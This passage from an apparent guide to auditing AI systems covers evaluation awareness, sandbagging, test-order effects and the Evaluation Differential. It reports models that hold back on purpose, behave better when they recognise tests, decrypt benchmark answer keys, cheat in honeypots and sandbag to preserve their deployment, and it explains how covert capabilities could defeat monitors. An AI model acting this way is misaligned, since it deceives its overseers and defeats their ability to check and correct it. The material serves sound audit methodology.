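An auditor can avoid this circular reasoning by using evidence that would look different if the model were hiding its aims or abilities. One way to get such evidence is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, to bring out what it can do. If a model scores low because it is holding back, training that rewards success should raise the score quickly. Anthropic used ordinary prompting without targeted fine-tuning for its sabotage tests, and says the model might have succeeded under other circumstances. METR recommended fine-tuning to find out how well the model could disguise harmful reasoning. The results can be hard to interpret, because the training may have taught the model a new skill, and the fine-tuned model may no longer behave like the released one. Fine-tuning is most useful when the score stays low, since that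 makes a real lack of ability more likely. However, training by reward can only strengthen successes that the model produces at least occasionally, so the auditor should also include worked solutions in the training.

Auditors can also test the alignment assessment on models with known faults, as Anthropic did with models it had trained or prompted to misbehave. Its automated audit identified 7 of 10 planted quirks in versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5, and one of the three it missed was a form of passive sandbagging on research that could pass for ordinary weakness. In a later trial, a person working with an automated agent picked out all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag the two harmless ones. These trials don't depend on Opus 4.6 being honest, since it wasn't the model under test. But all the test models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and only one trial used a fault that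 Anthropic had worked hard to hide.

Records of real use avoid the problem of artificial scenarios. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is good evidence against frequent, visible misbehaviour, but weaker evidence against misbehaviour that a model delays or that happens where nobody is looking. Even serious incidents can go unnoticed for some time. According to a follow-up letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, the earliest of three cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's models took place in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts only on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The incidents happened during evaluations,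 which a developer can presumably watch more closely than public use.

That leaves expectations about training, which matter a lot in practice. Anthropic argues that its training tasks are too narrow to reward power-seeking, and that its researchers have found it hard to produce coherent harmful goals even on purpose. This evidence doesn't depend on how the finished model behaves in a test. But it weakens as models change, and Anthropic says the argument works only when a similar, not much weaker model is in use and has a clean record. METR thought Opus 4.6 might already differ too much from Opus 4.5 for the older model's record to offer strong assurance.

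An author at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached a similar view of a later model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 7, 2026) concluded that the model had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. The Redwood author agreed "substantially on priors" (mostly because of what seemed likely before the assessment), but found fairly weak evidence that the assessment would have caught a misaligned model. Two people can agree that a model is probably safe and still disagree about whether the audit showed it. An auditor whose agreement also rests mostly on priors should say so in the report, because readers will otherwise assume the conclusion came from the tests.

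### When parallel lines of argument fail together

By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in its new Risk Report, citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. It plans to make its tests more realistic and to keep parallel arguments that don't depend on realistic behavioural tests, such as arguments based on monitoring models in use.

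This is a sensible plan, because an argument that doesn't depend on the model mistaking a test for real work can still hold when that mistake becomes rare. But monitoring also rests on assumptions. Kumari reports that Anthropic has doubts about monitoring too, since models may understand how they are being watched better than researchers think, which would make it less certain that they can't exploit gaps. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic explained that evidence of limited capability often gave it confidence that a simple monitoring measure would be enough. If the model was sandbagging when it produced that evidence, the alignment assessment and the monitoring could both fail for the same reason.

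The August report's structure makes this dependence easier to see. Its first claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to get around oversight unnoticed. A similar claim came third in the February argument. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. He thinks the claim is probably true for now, but objects that the evidence for it comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise.

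He makes a related objection to the claim that Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if a model had widespread misalignment that nobody knew about. Misalignment that was both widespread and unknown would already have escaped the tests and monitoring, so the same safeguards would be less likely to catch its effects. An auditor therefore can't multiply the failure rates of two checks as if they were unrelated, because a check that works well against ordinary faults may work badly against the faults that the other check missed.

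Lines of argument can also share a tool. Sonnet 4.5 graded the transcripts in the search for sandbagging, and Opus 4.5 rated the training tasks for signs that they rewarded seeking power. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds that Opus 4.6 helped debug the infrastructure for its own evaluation. If closely related models share a blind spot, it could affect all of these checks, even if none of the models is trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic judged deliberate cooperation between its models unlikely, partly because researchers had spent tens of hours reading transcripts, many of them picked without using a model's scores. METR recommended using several different models for important reviews, ideally with people verifying the judgements.

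Before counting two arguments as separate, an auditor should look for a single plausible fact that would undermine both. In the invented office audit, the company might offer the access log and a monthly security summary as two confirmations that the agent stays within its permissions. If the security team compiles the summary from the log, both confirmations fail if the agent can edit the log. A separate record on the file server that the agent cannot reach would still show that someone had opened the finance folder.

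## Testing for order effects and measuring properties together

Testing one part of a claim can change the test result for the other part, even when neither relies on the other. In the invented office audit, the agent took the permission test with notes left over from the task test, and nobody knows how those notes affected the 190 clean runs. An auditor who holds a snapshot can find out by giving the tests to fresh copies in different orders.

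### Four groups of fresh copies

A is the task test and B is the permission test. The auditor restores 800 copies of the May snapshot and divides them at random into four groups. Each copy has its own files and mailbox and starts with an empty memory. It handles one request per test, and the auditor resets nothing between the two tests of a pair. The expense tool stays on throughout, which gives the agent more ways to break a permission than it had in the original test. These results are invented.

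| Group | Completed the task | Stayed within permissions |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 180 of 200 | – |
| B only | – | 180 of 200 |
| A, then B | 181 of 200 | 156 of 200 |
| B, then A | 179 of 200 | 182 of 200 |

The agent stays within its permissions in 90% of runs when it takes that test alone, and in 78% after the task test. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 200 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 200) ≈ 0.036,

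so the gap of 12 points is about 3.3 standard errors. If the earlier task made no difference, a gap this large would turn up roughly once in a thousand such comparisons. The 95% interval runs from about 5 to 19 points, so the auditor can be confident that there is a disturbance but knows its size only roughly.

Task completion barely changes, from 90% when tested alone to 89.5% after the permission test. But with groups of 200, the auditor could easily miss a real change of 5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%, the auditor would need about 680 copies in each group.

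The groups that take a single test check the set-up. A copy that takes the permission test first is in the same position as a copy that takes only that test, so the two groups should give similar results. Here the figures, 180 and 182, differ by no more than chance would explain. A large difference would suggest that the restoration had failed, or that the vendor had changed how it serves the model between one group and the next.

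The calculation also assumes 200 independent runs. If a single agent worked through 200 tasks and then 200 permission requests, all of the later runs would share its notes, and the formula would understate the uncertainty. The formula also understates it when the auditor writes 20 scenarios and repeats each one ten times. It helps to use the same scenarios in every group and compare the groups scenario by scenario.

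A gap shows that something in the earlier session affects the result, but not what. The auditor can add a fifth group that does unrelated work of similar length, such as reformatting a document, before the permission test. If these copies also fall to 78%, a long session is probably enough to cause the drop. If they stay near 90%, the cause is more likely to be something particular to the office tasks. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, used similar controls to study how five models choose between "he" and "she" for a person of unstated gender. They compared the models' choices when the test sentence appeared alone, after an unrelated sentence, and after a sentence containing a pronoun for somebody else. The unrelated sentences shifted the choices a little, but in four of the five models the shift was smaller than with the other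 person's pronoun. For the office agent, the auditor could also delete either the notes or the conversation between the tests, and keep the other, to see which one causes the effect.

An auditor who can reach the agent only through the vendor's interface may have no way to restore it to an earlier state. Repeating the first test after the second is a partial substitute. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, did this with 325 people and 12 sets of issues. They expected people to repeat their answer when asked the same question twice in a row, but to become less predictable when a different question came in between, and they report that the results support this. With the office agent, a drop between the first and second permission tests would suggest that the tasks in between caused it, unless the first permission test had itself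 changed the agent.

### What to do about a disturbance

Resetting the agent before each permission run brings the rate back to about 90%. That figure describes a newly installed agent, so it applies to a company that starts every request in a new session with an empty memory.

Running the permission test before the tasks gives the same figure with fewer copies. Since that test has no visible effect on the tasks, one group can supply both results. This wouldn't work if each test disturbed the other, because whichever came second would be affected.

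Both remedies can remove the finding that matters most to the company. An agent that keeps its notes will almost always have done some work before it encounters a forbidden folder, so 78% may be closer to the rate in the office. The auditor should then report both rates with their conditions, 90% for a freshly restored agent and 78% after one ordinary task.

### The Clinton and Gore poll

Survey researchers have known about order effects for decades. In September 1997, Gallup asked half of its roughly 1,000 respondents whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and then asked the same about Al Gore. The other half heard the questions in the opposite order. Clinton's rating was 50% when his question came first and 57% when it came second, while Gore's was 68% and 60%. According to *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, differences of this size are not due to chance. Zheng Wang,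 who studies these effects, told Inside Science that people don't hold fixed opinions on complex issues but form them on the spot, so an earlier question influences the opinion they form.

According to *Order Effects in Sequential Measurements* (2012), researchers long explained such effects with ordinary probability, for example as people updating their beliefs. Wang and Busemeyer (2013) instead borrowed the mathematics of quantum measurement, without claiming that the brain is a quantum device. Their model predicts a regularity called the QQ equality (for "quantum question"). If P_AB is the probability of a pair of answers when question A comes first, and P_BA when B comes first, then

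P_AB(A yes, B no) + P_AB(A no, B yes) = P_BA(B yes, A no) + P_BA(B no, A yes).

The equality means that the two answers are as likely to disagree in one order as in the other. In the Gallup poll, they disagreed 22.1% of the time in one order and 22.5% in the other, although the separate ratings moved by 7 and 8 points. Wang and co-workers later found that the equality holds closely across 72 datasets, most of them from national surveys.

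The simplest version of the model explains the equality. It represents a person's opinion as an arrow and each question as a pair of perpendicular axes, one for yes and one for no. Answering a question turns the arrow onto one of that question's axes, and the chance of each answer to the next question then depends only on the angle between the two pairs of axes. That angle is the same in either order, so the chance that the two answers differ is also the same.

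The equality also holds under a much simpler mechanism, in which people sometimes just repeat their first answer, as Kang (2026) proves in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 80% say yes to A and 40% say yes to B when each comes first, and that half of the time the second answer copies the first. Then 60% say yes to whichever question comes second, so A falls by 20 points and B rises by 20, but the two answers disagree 28% of the time in either order. This mechanism isn't a good general account of people, since it predicts that order effects grow with the gap between the two opinions, and Wang and co-workers found almost no such relation. But it shows that two tests can disturb each other badly and still satisfy the equality. An auditor should first compare each test's results when it comes first and when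 it comes second, and never treat a QQ result as proof that the order made no difference.

### Kang's pilot on a language model

Kang then applied the equality to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, using 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from historical surveys, three were the same kind of question with different names, and five were new. Kang read the model's probability for each permitted answer to the first question, rather than collecting answers from many runs. Kang then entered each possible first answer into the conversation in turn and read the probabilities for the second question.

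The equality failed for 13 pairs and held for five, but these results mean little because the answers in 17 of the 18 pairs were near-deterministic. Kang defines this as one answer having a probability above 99% in more than half of the readings. Asking the model to answer as an average American of the survey year hardly helped, since seven of the eight pairs tested that way were still near-deterministic. When a model is this certain, a single answer that changes with the order can move the result from one extreme to the other, and very different mechanisms can produce the same pattern.

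A pass can be misleading, as one pair of questions satisfied the equality even though their order strongly affected the answers. In one order, the model answered yes to both questions with a probability of 39% and no to both with a probability of 61%. In the other order, it always answered no to both. The probability of answering yes to each question therefore differed by 39 percentage points between the orders, but the equality held because the two answers always matched.

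The answer labels mattered too. When Kang swapped the letters A and B between the two answer options, the verdict changed on 4 of 13 pairs. On another pair, the difference in disagreement went from −0.56 to +0.92. The average of those two values, 0.18, is far from both.

The pilot covers one small model, but the problem also applies to the office agent. If the agent passed the permission test 200 times out of 200 in every order, the requests might be too easy to reveal a disturbance. The auditor needs a few trial runs to find requests on which the agent sometimes fails. Kang also kept the readings from sharing stored computation, but a later check on newer software showed that generating text for many conversations in one batch distorted the output. Kang repeated the relevant checks one conversation at a time, and every verdict stayed the same. An auditor who runs hundreds of copies in parallel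 should confirm that a copy behaves the same way when it runs alone.

### The dispute over contextuality

Some researchers describe language models as contextual, which is a stronger claim than that one question influences the next. In its technical sense, "contextual" means that the answers depend on context in a way that direct influence can't explain.

The main method for separating the two, Contextuality-by-Default, treats "the answer to B when it comes first" and "the answer to B when it comes second" as different quantities. It then allows for the change between them. For two yes-or-no questions, Kang shows that the test comes down to

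|q| ≤ |change in A's yes rate| + |change in B's yes rate|,

where q is the difference between the two orders in how often the answers disagree. Only if q exceeds the right-hand side is there anything left over to call contextual. For the office agent, task completion differs by 1 point between the two orders and the permission rate by 13. The share of copies that pass one test and fail the other could therefore differ by up to 14 points between the orders without any contextuality.

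In *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language*, Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim, that meaning doesn't exist before the act of interpretation. Their evidence comes from giving separate instances of a model different personas, such as a bus driver or a foreign surgeon, and asking each to interpret ambiguous words such as "bank" and "bat". They combined the correlations between interpretations into a number S, which should stay between −2 and 2 if the answers have values that don't depend on the context. S fell outside that range for 577 of 1,621 combinations of settings.

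Their set-up doesn't seem able to support that. The instances shared no information, and by Bell's theorem, the physics result behind this test, the long-run value of S stays within the range for any ordinary computations separated in this way. Values outside it presumably come from chance, since there were only ten trials per setting, or from how the interpretations were coded and combined.

Kumar and colleagues offer better evidence, because their analysis allows for direct influence. They still found contextuality in 19% to 52% of sentence pairs across models. However, the result depended on which of the two pronouns the prompt listed first. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B, contextuality appeared in more than a quarter of pairs with the masculine pronoun first and in only 3% with the feminine one first.

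Other analyses that allow for direct influence in the same way have usually found no contextuality left over. *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?* (2015) applied the method to survey data on question order. In one Pew poll, the rate of disagreement changed by about 5 points between the orders, less than the 8.5-point total shift in the separate answers. *Exploration of Contextuality in a Psychophysical Double-Detection Experiment* (2016) cites a published review of many behavioural and social studies, in which this method found every system non-contextual, and adds that some direct influence should be expected in nearly all human behaviour. Kang's pilot found no pair that was clearly contextual, although two of the 18 remained undecided, as did three of the eight when the model answered as a survey respondent. *Evaluating Sovereign Enterprise Language Models with Ontology-Guided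 Distillation and Contextuality Auditing* (2026) proposes asking a company's model the same business question in different roles, such as business owner and risk reviewer, and sending any leftover inconsistency to further review. Kang reports that the pilot of this method found none after the correction. Human behaviour can be contextual in this sense, since *True Contextuality in a Psychophysical Experiment* (2018) found contextuality in individuals in an experiment where direct influence could not fully explain the results.

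An auditor doesn't have to settle this dispute, because the drop from 90% to 78% is real and the remedies are the same whichever side is right. Kumar and colleagues argue that where contextuality is present, no general correction will work and each context needs its own evaluation. That is sound advice for the office agent even if all of the disturbance is direct influence, because an auditor can't predict much about the drop after one kind of task from a 12-point drop after another. Correcting each rate separately also doesn't show how often the agent passes both tests.

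### When the test design produces the result

Order is only one feature of a test that can change its result. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (Bronder, 2026) kept the model fixed and varied the test. The model, GLM-5.2, played a text adventure on a limited budget and had to say how its quest had ended. The game software recorded the true outcome, so no judge was needed. A real success ended the game automatically, so every claim to have completed the quest was false.

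At first the model could call the quest only "complete" or "unreachable", and it made one of these strong claims in 38 of 40 games. When Bronder added the option "incomplete", the model made a strong claim in 7 of 40 games and chose the new option in 28. The two sets of games ran at different times, so changes by the provider may have contributed to the difference. An audit that offered only the first two options would have made the model look far more overconfident.

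Telling the model in one sentence what counted as success had a similar effect. False verdicts fell from 18 of 59 games to 0 of 58, but the model also gave a verdict in only 10 games, down from 43. Among the games with a verdict, false ones fell from 18 of 43 to 0 of 10. The improvement is probably real, but ten games are too few to show that false verdicts had disappeared.

The same game, repeated unchanged, could also end differently. In three of the four starting positions, no single outcome occurred in eight or more of the ten repeats. In one of them, the model declared the quest complete five times and unreachable four times, and ran out of budget once. A single run would have made whichever verdict it produced look like a stable trait. The scoring also introduced errors. A second model, which translated the player's text into game commands, recorded "But I do not halt yet" as a decision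 to stop and declare the quest complete.

Bronder's preliminary study covers one model in one invented world, and an AI system did much of the analysis, although Bronder has released the logs. The effect sizes may not carry over to other settings, but the checks take little effort and can be used elsewhere. Bronder recommends letting the model give a weaker answer, running a version that states the success criterion, counting how many runs reach a decision, and repeating each set-up at least ten times. The wording, budget and scoring must therefore be identical across the four groups of office agents, or the auditor could mistake a change in the test for an effect of order.

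### Scoring both properties in the same run

None of the four groups shows how often the agent finishes a job without breaking a permission, because the ordinary task and the forbidden folder came in separate requests. To measure that, the auditor gives each of 200 fresh copies a single request that includes both a task and a forbidden folder that would make it easier, then scores every run on whether the agent finished the task and whether it broke a permission. These counts are also invented.

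| | Stayed within permissions | Broke a permission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| Did not complete it | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The agent did both in 150 of 200 runs (75%, with a 95% interval of roughly 69% to 81%). Separate tests with the same totals would only have narrowed this figure to a range.

The table also shows that the two properties are correlated. If they were unrelated, about 144 runs would have passed on both and 4 would have failed on both, but the actual counts are 150 and 10. The agent broke a permission in 6% of the runs it completed and in 25% of those it didn't, so it doesn't finish most of its work by opening forbidden folders. It seems more likely to break the rules when a job is going badly, although a forbidden step could also have made some of the jobs fail. To find out, the auditor would have to read the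 transcripts of the ten runs that failed on both.

Same-run scoring is the most direct evidence for a run-level claim, and it avoids carry-over from one test to the next. However, it uses requests that contain a temptation. The agent completed 80% of these, compared with 90% of the ordinary ones, perhaps because the work is harder for an agent that stays out of the folder. The 75% therefore describes requests with a temptation, and the company's usual requests may go better.

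Runs that stop early are another problem, because an agent that gives up before it opens the shared drive stays within its permissions without showing restraint. Suppose this happened in 12 of the 30 runs in which the agent failed the task but stayed within its permissions. Only 188 runs would then have tested its restraint, and it would have passed in 168 of them, or 89%. The change is small here, but it would be large for an agent that often gives up. The auditor should record whether each run reached a point where the agent could have broken a permission. Bronder's count of games without a verdict is a useful precedent.

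The two properties also have to be scored independently. A staff member who knows that the agent opened the finance folder may reject work they would otherwise have accepted, which would make the properties look more closely linked than they are. It is safer for one person to judge the finished work without seeing the log and another to check the log.

Separate tests are still better for examining one property closely. A permission test can use much stronger temptations than any ordinary job contains, and a task test can cover work that involves no restricted folders. Separate tests are also enough for a system-level claim if the four-group check finds no disturbance or the auditor reports the condition under which each rate was measured. They are necessary when one test needs a helpful-only variant, or steering that would spoil the other result, because no single run can then supply both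 scores.

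## Correcting for evaluation awareness

Both permission rates for the invented office agent, 90% for a fresh copy and 78% after one ordinary task, come from tests. If the agent recognised them as tests, it may break its permissions more or less often at work than either rate suggests. Changing the order of the tests won't reveal this, because every copy in every group could have noticed the same signs of a test. The auditor has to compare how the agent behaves in test-like runs and in runs that look like ordinary work.

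### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define a measure for this comparison. The Evaluation Differential (ED) is the rate of a behaviour in test-like contexts minus its rate in deployment-like contexts, where the model faces the same tasks in both. If P_T is the rate in test-like contexts and P_D the rate in deployment-like ones, then

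ED = P_T − P_D.

For a bad behaviour, such as breaking a permission, a negative ED means that the test makes the model look safer than it is. For a good behaviour, such as completing a task, a positive ED means that the test makes the model look better than it is. Each behaviour has its own ED, so a single number can't correct all of a model's results.

The definition doesn't require the model to recognise anything. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, which found that scores for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether users phrased their messages as questions. A gap like that limits a claim whatever causes the gap, and an auditor can measure it by scoring the model's behaviour, without access to its internals.

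Averaging over many runs cannot reveal the ED. The paper proves this with two imaginary models, which an auditor tests in equal numbers of test-like and deployment-like contexts. One switches its behaviour completely between the contexts, and the other behaves the same way in both.

| Model | Rate in test-like contexts | Rate in deployment-like contexts | Average | ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 100% | 0% | 50% | +100 points |
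| Steady | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The average gives the auditor one equation, ½P_T + ½P_D = 50%, with two unknown rates. More runs would make the 50% estimate more precise but would not separate the two rates. Most audits are in a worse position because all their runs are test-like, so P_D doesn't enter the average.

### Which claims survive a differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues work through an example with made-up figures. A test finds scheming, which roughly means pursuing hidden aims by covert means, in 5% of runs. A developer claims on this basis that the model schemes in at most 10% of runs in real use. Other evidence then suggests an ED of −20 points, because the model suppresses scheming when it is being tested. The rate in use is therefore

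P_D = P_T − ED = 5% − (−20%) = 25%,

which is far above the limit. More generally, if τ is the limit, the claim P_D ≤ τ fails whenever ED is below P_T − τ. Here that value is −5 points, so even an ED of −6 would have been enough to break the claim.

The paper sorts claims into four classes according to what an ED does to them.

| Class | When it applies | What the auditor can still claim |
|---|---|---|
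| Stable | The claim is only that the model can do something, or the ED is known to make the test figure a cautious one | The original claim, limited to the tested conditions or worded as a bound |
| Degraded | The claim gives a rate in use, and the ED is material | A weaker statement, with a direction if the auditor knows it |
| Inverted | The ED is large enough to carry the rate in use past the limit | Only a claim about behaviour in the test |
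| Undetermined | Nobody can estimate the ED | The weakened claim, with a note of what evidence is missing |

The same result can fall into two classes, depending on what someone claims from it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs in which the model recognised the web-search benchmark it was taking, then found and decrypted the answers. The claim that Opus 4.6 can score well on BrowseComp is stable, but the claim that it would succeed equally often at real web research is degraded, because real research questions have no answer key to decrypt.

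An ED can be undetermined for practical reasons, such as a lack of access or money, or because the task exists only as a test. Nobody uses a competition puzzle at work, for example, so there is no ordinary version to compare it with.

An auditor who has measured P_D directly can compare it with the limit and doesn't need the ED. The formula is therefore useful mainly when the auditor borrows an ED from another test, as in the scheming example, but the borrowed figure may not fit. For example, if a test gives a misbehaviour rate of 5% and the borrowed ED is +10 points, the implied rate in use is −5%, which is impossible. Borrowing only the direction of an ED is usually safer than borrowing its size, though the auditor still needs a reason to think the direction carries over.

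### Measuring the differential for the office agent

To estimate the ED of permission breaches, the auditor gives the agent the same jobs in a form that resembles real work. In the invented audit, fresh copies of the May snapshot broke a permission in 20 of 200 test runs, or 10%. The auditor rewrites those 200 requests, giving the forbidden folder a name from the company's real drive, placing the request in the middle of an email thread, and adding the usual newsletters and meeting invitations to the mailbox. Everything else stays the same, including the tools and the difficulty of the job.

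The agent breaks a permission in 36 of the 200 rewritten runs, or 18%, which gives an ED of −8 points. The 95% interval for the ED is about −15 to −1 points, so the test probably understates the agent's breach rate, but by an uncertain amount. Suppose the company will accept breaches in at most 15% of runs with such a temptation. Only the test figure is within that limit, but the interval around the 18% is about 13% to 23%, so the auditor can't yet say whether the agent meets the limit. If 1,000 rewritten runs gave the same rate, the interval would narrow to about 16% to 20%, and the claim would be inverted.

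The comparison depends on scoring both sets of runs the same way, so the scorer shouldn't know which runs are realistic. Vishwarupe and colleagues also recommend asking people who don't know the source of each request to sort the test-like requests from the realistic ones. If they can do so easily, the two sets differ in ways a person can see. Even if they can't, the model may still detect differences that people overlook. The auditor can then remove suspicious details one at a time, starting with the folder name, to find out which ones change the breach rate.

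A model may also recognise runs that were meant to be realistic as tests. *How we measure alignment* describes a method in which a model continues real conversations from which OpenAI has removed identifying details. For agents, a second language model simulates the tools' replies, using a copy of the code repository and a record of the original session. The tasks are real, but an inconsistency in a simulated reply can still show the model that it is in a simulation. An auditor who used such runs as the deployment-like condition might find an ED near zero only because the model had recognised both conditions as artificial.

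The auditor can check the simulation against periods of real use, but can't choose what happens in them. If the office rarely gives the agent a reason to open a forbidden folder, a month of logs may contain too few such cases to estimate a breach rate. Breach rates in ordinary use could also differ between settings, such as a finance team and a reception desk, so the auditor should build more than one realistic simulation and see whether the ED changes.

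### Models that look safer in tests

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to the Longterm Wiki, Apollo reported evaluation awareness "so strong" that it could not properly assess the model's alignment. A missing assessment isn't evidence for or against the model. An auditor who lists Apollo among the outside testers should say that it gave no assessment, because readers may otherwise assume that the model passed. A contributor to the discussion thread *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* guesses that Apollo had no access to the model's internals. A tester without that access can still build more realistic scenarios, but can't intervene on the model's internal recognition that it is being tested.

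The most direct evidence that awareness changes behaviour comes from a study by OpenAI and Apollo of training designed to reduce scheming. After the training, the model acted covertly less often in tests, but it was also more aware of its situation. Covert behaviour rose when the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about being tested, and fell when they introduced such reasoning. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that awareness accounts for at least part of the measured improvement, so the test results can't establish on their own that the model schemes less in use. They treat this as a risk of inversion rather than a proven case, for two reasons. A test with awareness suppressed still differs from real work in many ways, and OpenAI and Apollo set no limit against which to check the rate of covert behaviour.

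In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn, who worked on the study, says that awareness rose during a very short training run, even though the researchers had filtered out examples that showed it early in the training. The Longterm Wiki reports that the rate for OpenAI's o3 model rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. Both figures are low, so stated awareness could explain only a small part of a large fall in covert behaviour, unless the model often recognised the tests without saying so.

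A later result suggests a much larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, an environment that offers a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice told the model, in one line added to the start of the prompt, that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line had little effect on the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

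This was a few days' work with one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Across a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But Fable 5.2 did exploit flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. An auditor who had run only the honeypots would have reported that Fable 5.2 was unusually honest.

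Evaluation awareness also complicates comparisons between model generations. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. He interprets the similar scores as a decline because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. That interpretation is plausible if awareness makes a model behave better in tests. If awareness makes it behave worse, the newer model could have improved despite the similar scores, so the comparison needs an ED for each model.

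### Models that look worse in tests

OpenAI found the reverse effect in all six models it studied, with every model doing worse in the evaluation than in real use. The study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared how agents responded to safety-relevant warnings and obstacles in long tasks with how they handled comparable decisions in real use.

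Infobae reports that success rates were between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points lower in the test, called "Respecting warnings", than in real cases taken from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It also reports that, depending on the model, 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs included a statement in the reasoning that the model was being evaluated, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

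The model's success depended more on what it thought the test was measuring than on whether it noticed a test. It succeeded in 46.1% of runs overall, and in 61.3% of those where it correctly inferred that it was supposed to respect warnings. It succeeded in only 22.8% of the runs where it instead inferred that the test was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction will think it should ignore the warning.

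Those percentages only show an association, because the runs that guessed correctly may have differed in other ways. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the models. Telling a model that it was being evaluated produced no significant change, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. This is much better evidence that beliefs about the objective affect behaviour.

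The lack of a significant change is harder to interpret. Most test runs already contained a statement that the model was being evaluated, so telling the models may have added little. The result also doesn't clearly contradict peralice's. The line that peralice added announced a test but also mentioned that the benchmark measured agent behaviour, which may have been enough to hint at the objective to a model choosing whether to cheat. The two experiments also used different models and tasks, so nobody can yet tell which of these differences explains the results.

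Infobae notes that the OpenAI study matched test cases to real ones only approximately and covered six models, a small sample. If the real warnings were clearer or easier to follow than those in the test, some of the gap would come from difficulty, and the gap would not be an ED in the strict sense, which requires the same tasks. However, the claim that these models respect warnings at least as often in comparable programming work as in the test remains stable if the matching is good enough.

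According to OpenAI, models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use. An auditor could therefore still use the test as evidence that one model respects warnings more reliably than another, even though its scores underestimate how often either does so in practice.

OpenAI describes the gap as a feature of models with high rates of metagaming, which means reasoning about a test or its scoring instead of just doing the task. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) points out that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, and argues that researchers should study it while they can still observe it directly. The OpenAI result shows why the content of that reasoning deserves as much attention as its frequency, since two runs can both contain the thought "this is a test" and end in opposite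 actions.

### Finding the direction for each part

An auditor can't assume that awareness always makes a system look better, so they can't correct every part of a conjunctive claim in the same direction. The table gives some possibilities.

| Claim | What the model might do in the test | Error in the measured rate | The test makes the claim look |
|---|---|---|---|
| It completes most tasks | Find an answer key | Success too high | Too strong |
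| It lacks a dangerous skill | Underperform deliberately | Success too low | Too strong |
| It rarely cheats | Avoid an obvious trap | Cheating too low | Too strong |
| It respects warnings | Mistake a warning for an attack | Success too low | Too weak |
| It refuses harmful requests | Comply because nothing seems to be at stake | Refusals too low | Too weak |

In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem note that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when they see no real consequences. Models may also underperform deliberately. Kumari reports that Anthropic gives two possible reasons for this, a misaligned aim or a reluctance to behave dishonestly. A model that is reluctant to deceive might do badly on a test of covert sabotage because the test requires deception. In either case, the auditor would underestimate the model's ability.

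A model may misbehave even in an alignment test it recognises. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes Apollo's evaluation of Meta's Muse Spark, which had the highest rates of stated evaluation awareness Apollo had found so far. The model named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and described scenarios as classic alignment honeypots. It still took covert actions, and it sandbagged to preserve its deployment. Both the capability scores and the alignment results could therefore have been distorted, but for different reasons.

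Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas where following a rule meant setting aside a value such as sympathy. The researchers told the models either that someone might monitor their answers or that nobody would. Averaged over 32 values, the gap in rule-following between the two conditions ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across the models. About a quarter of the variation in the gaps was associated with the pairing of model and value, but the wording of the rule also differed from value to value, so the researchers couldn't fully separate its influence from that of the pairing. Monitoring isn't the same as testing, but the result is a good reason not to apply a correction for one behaviour to another.

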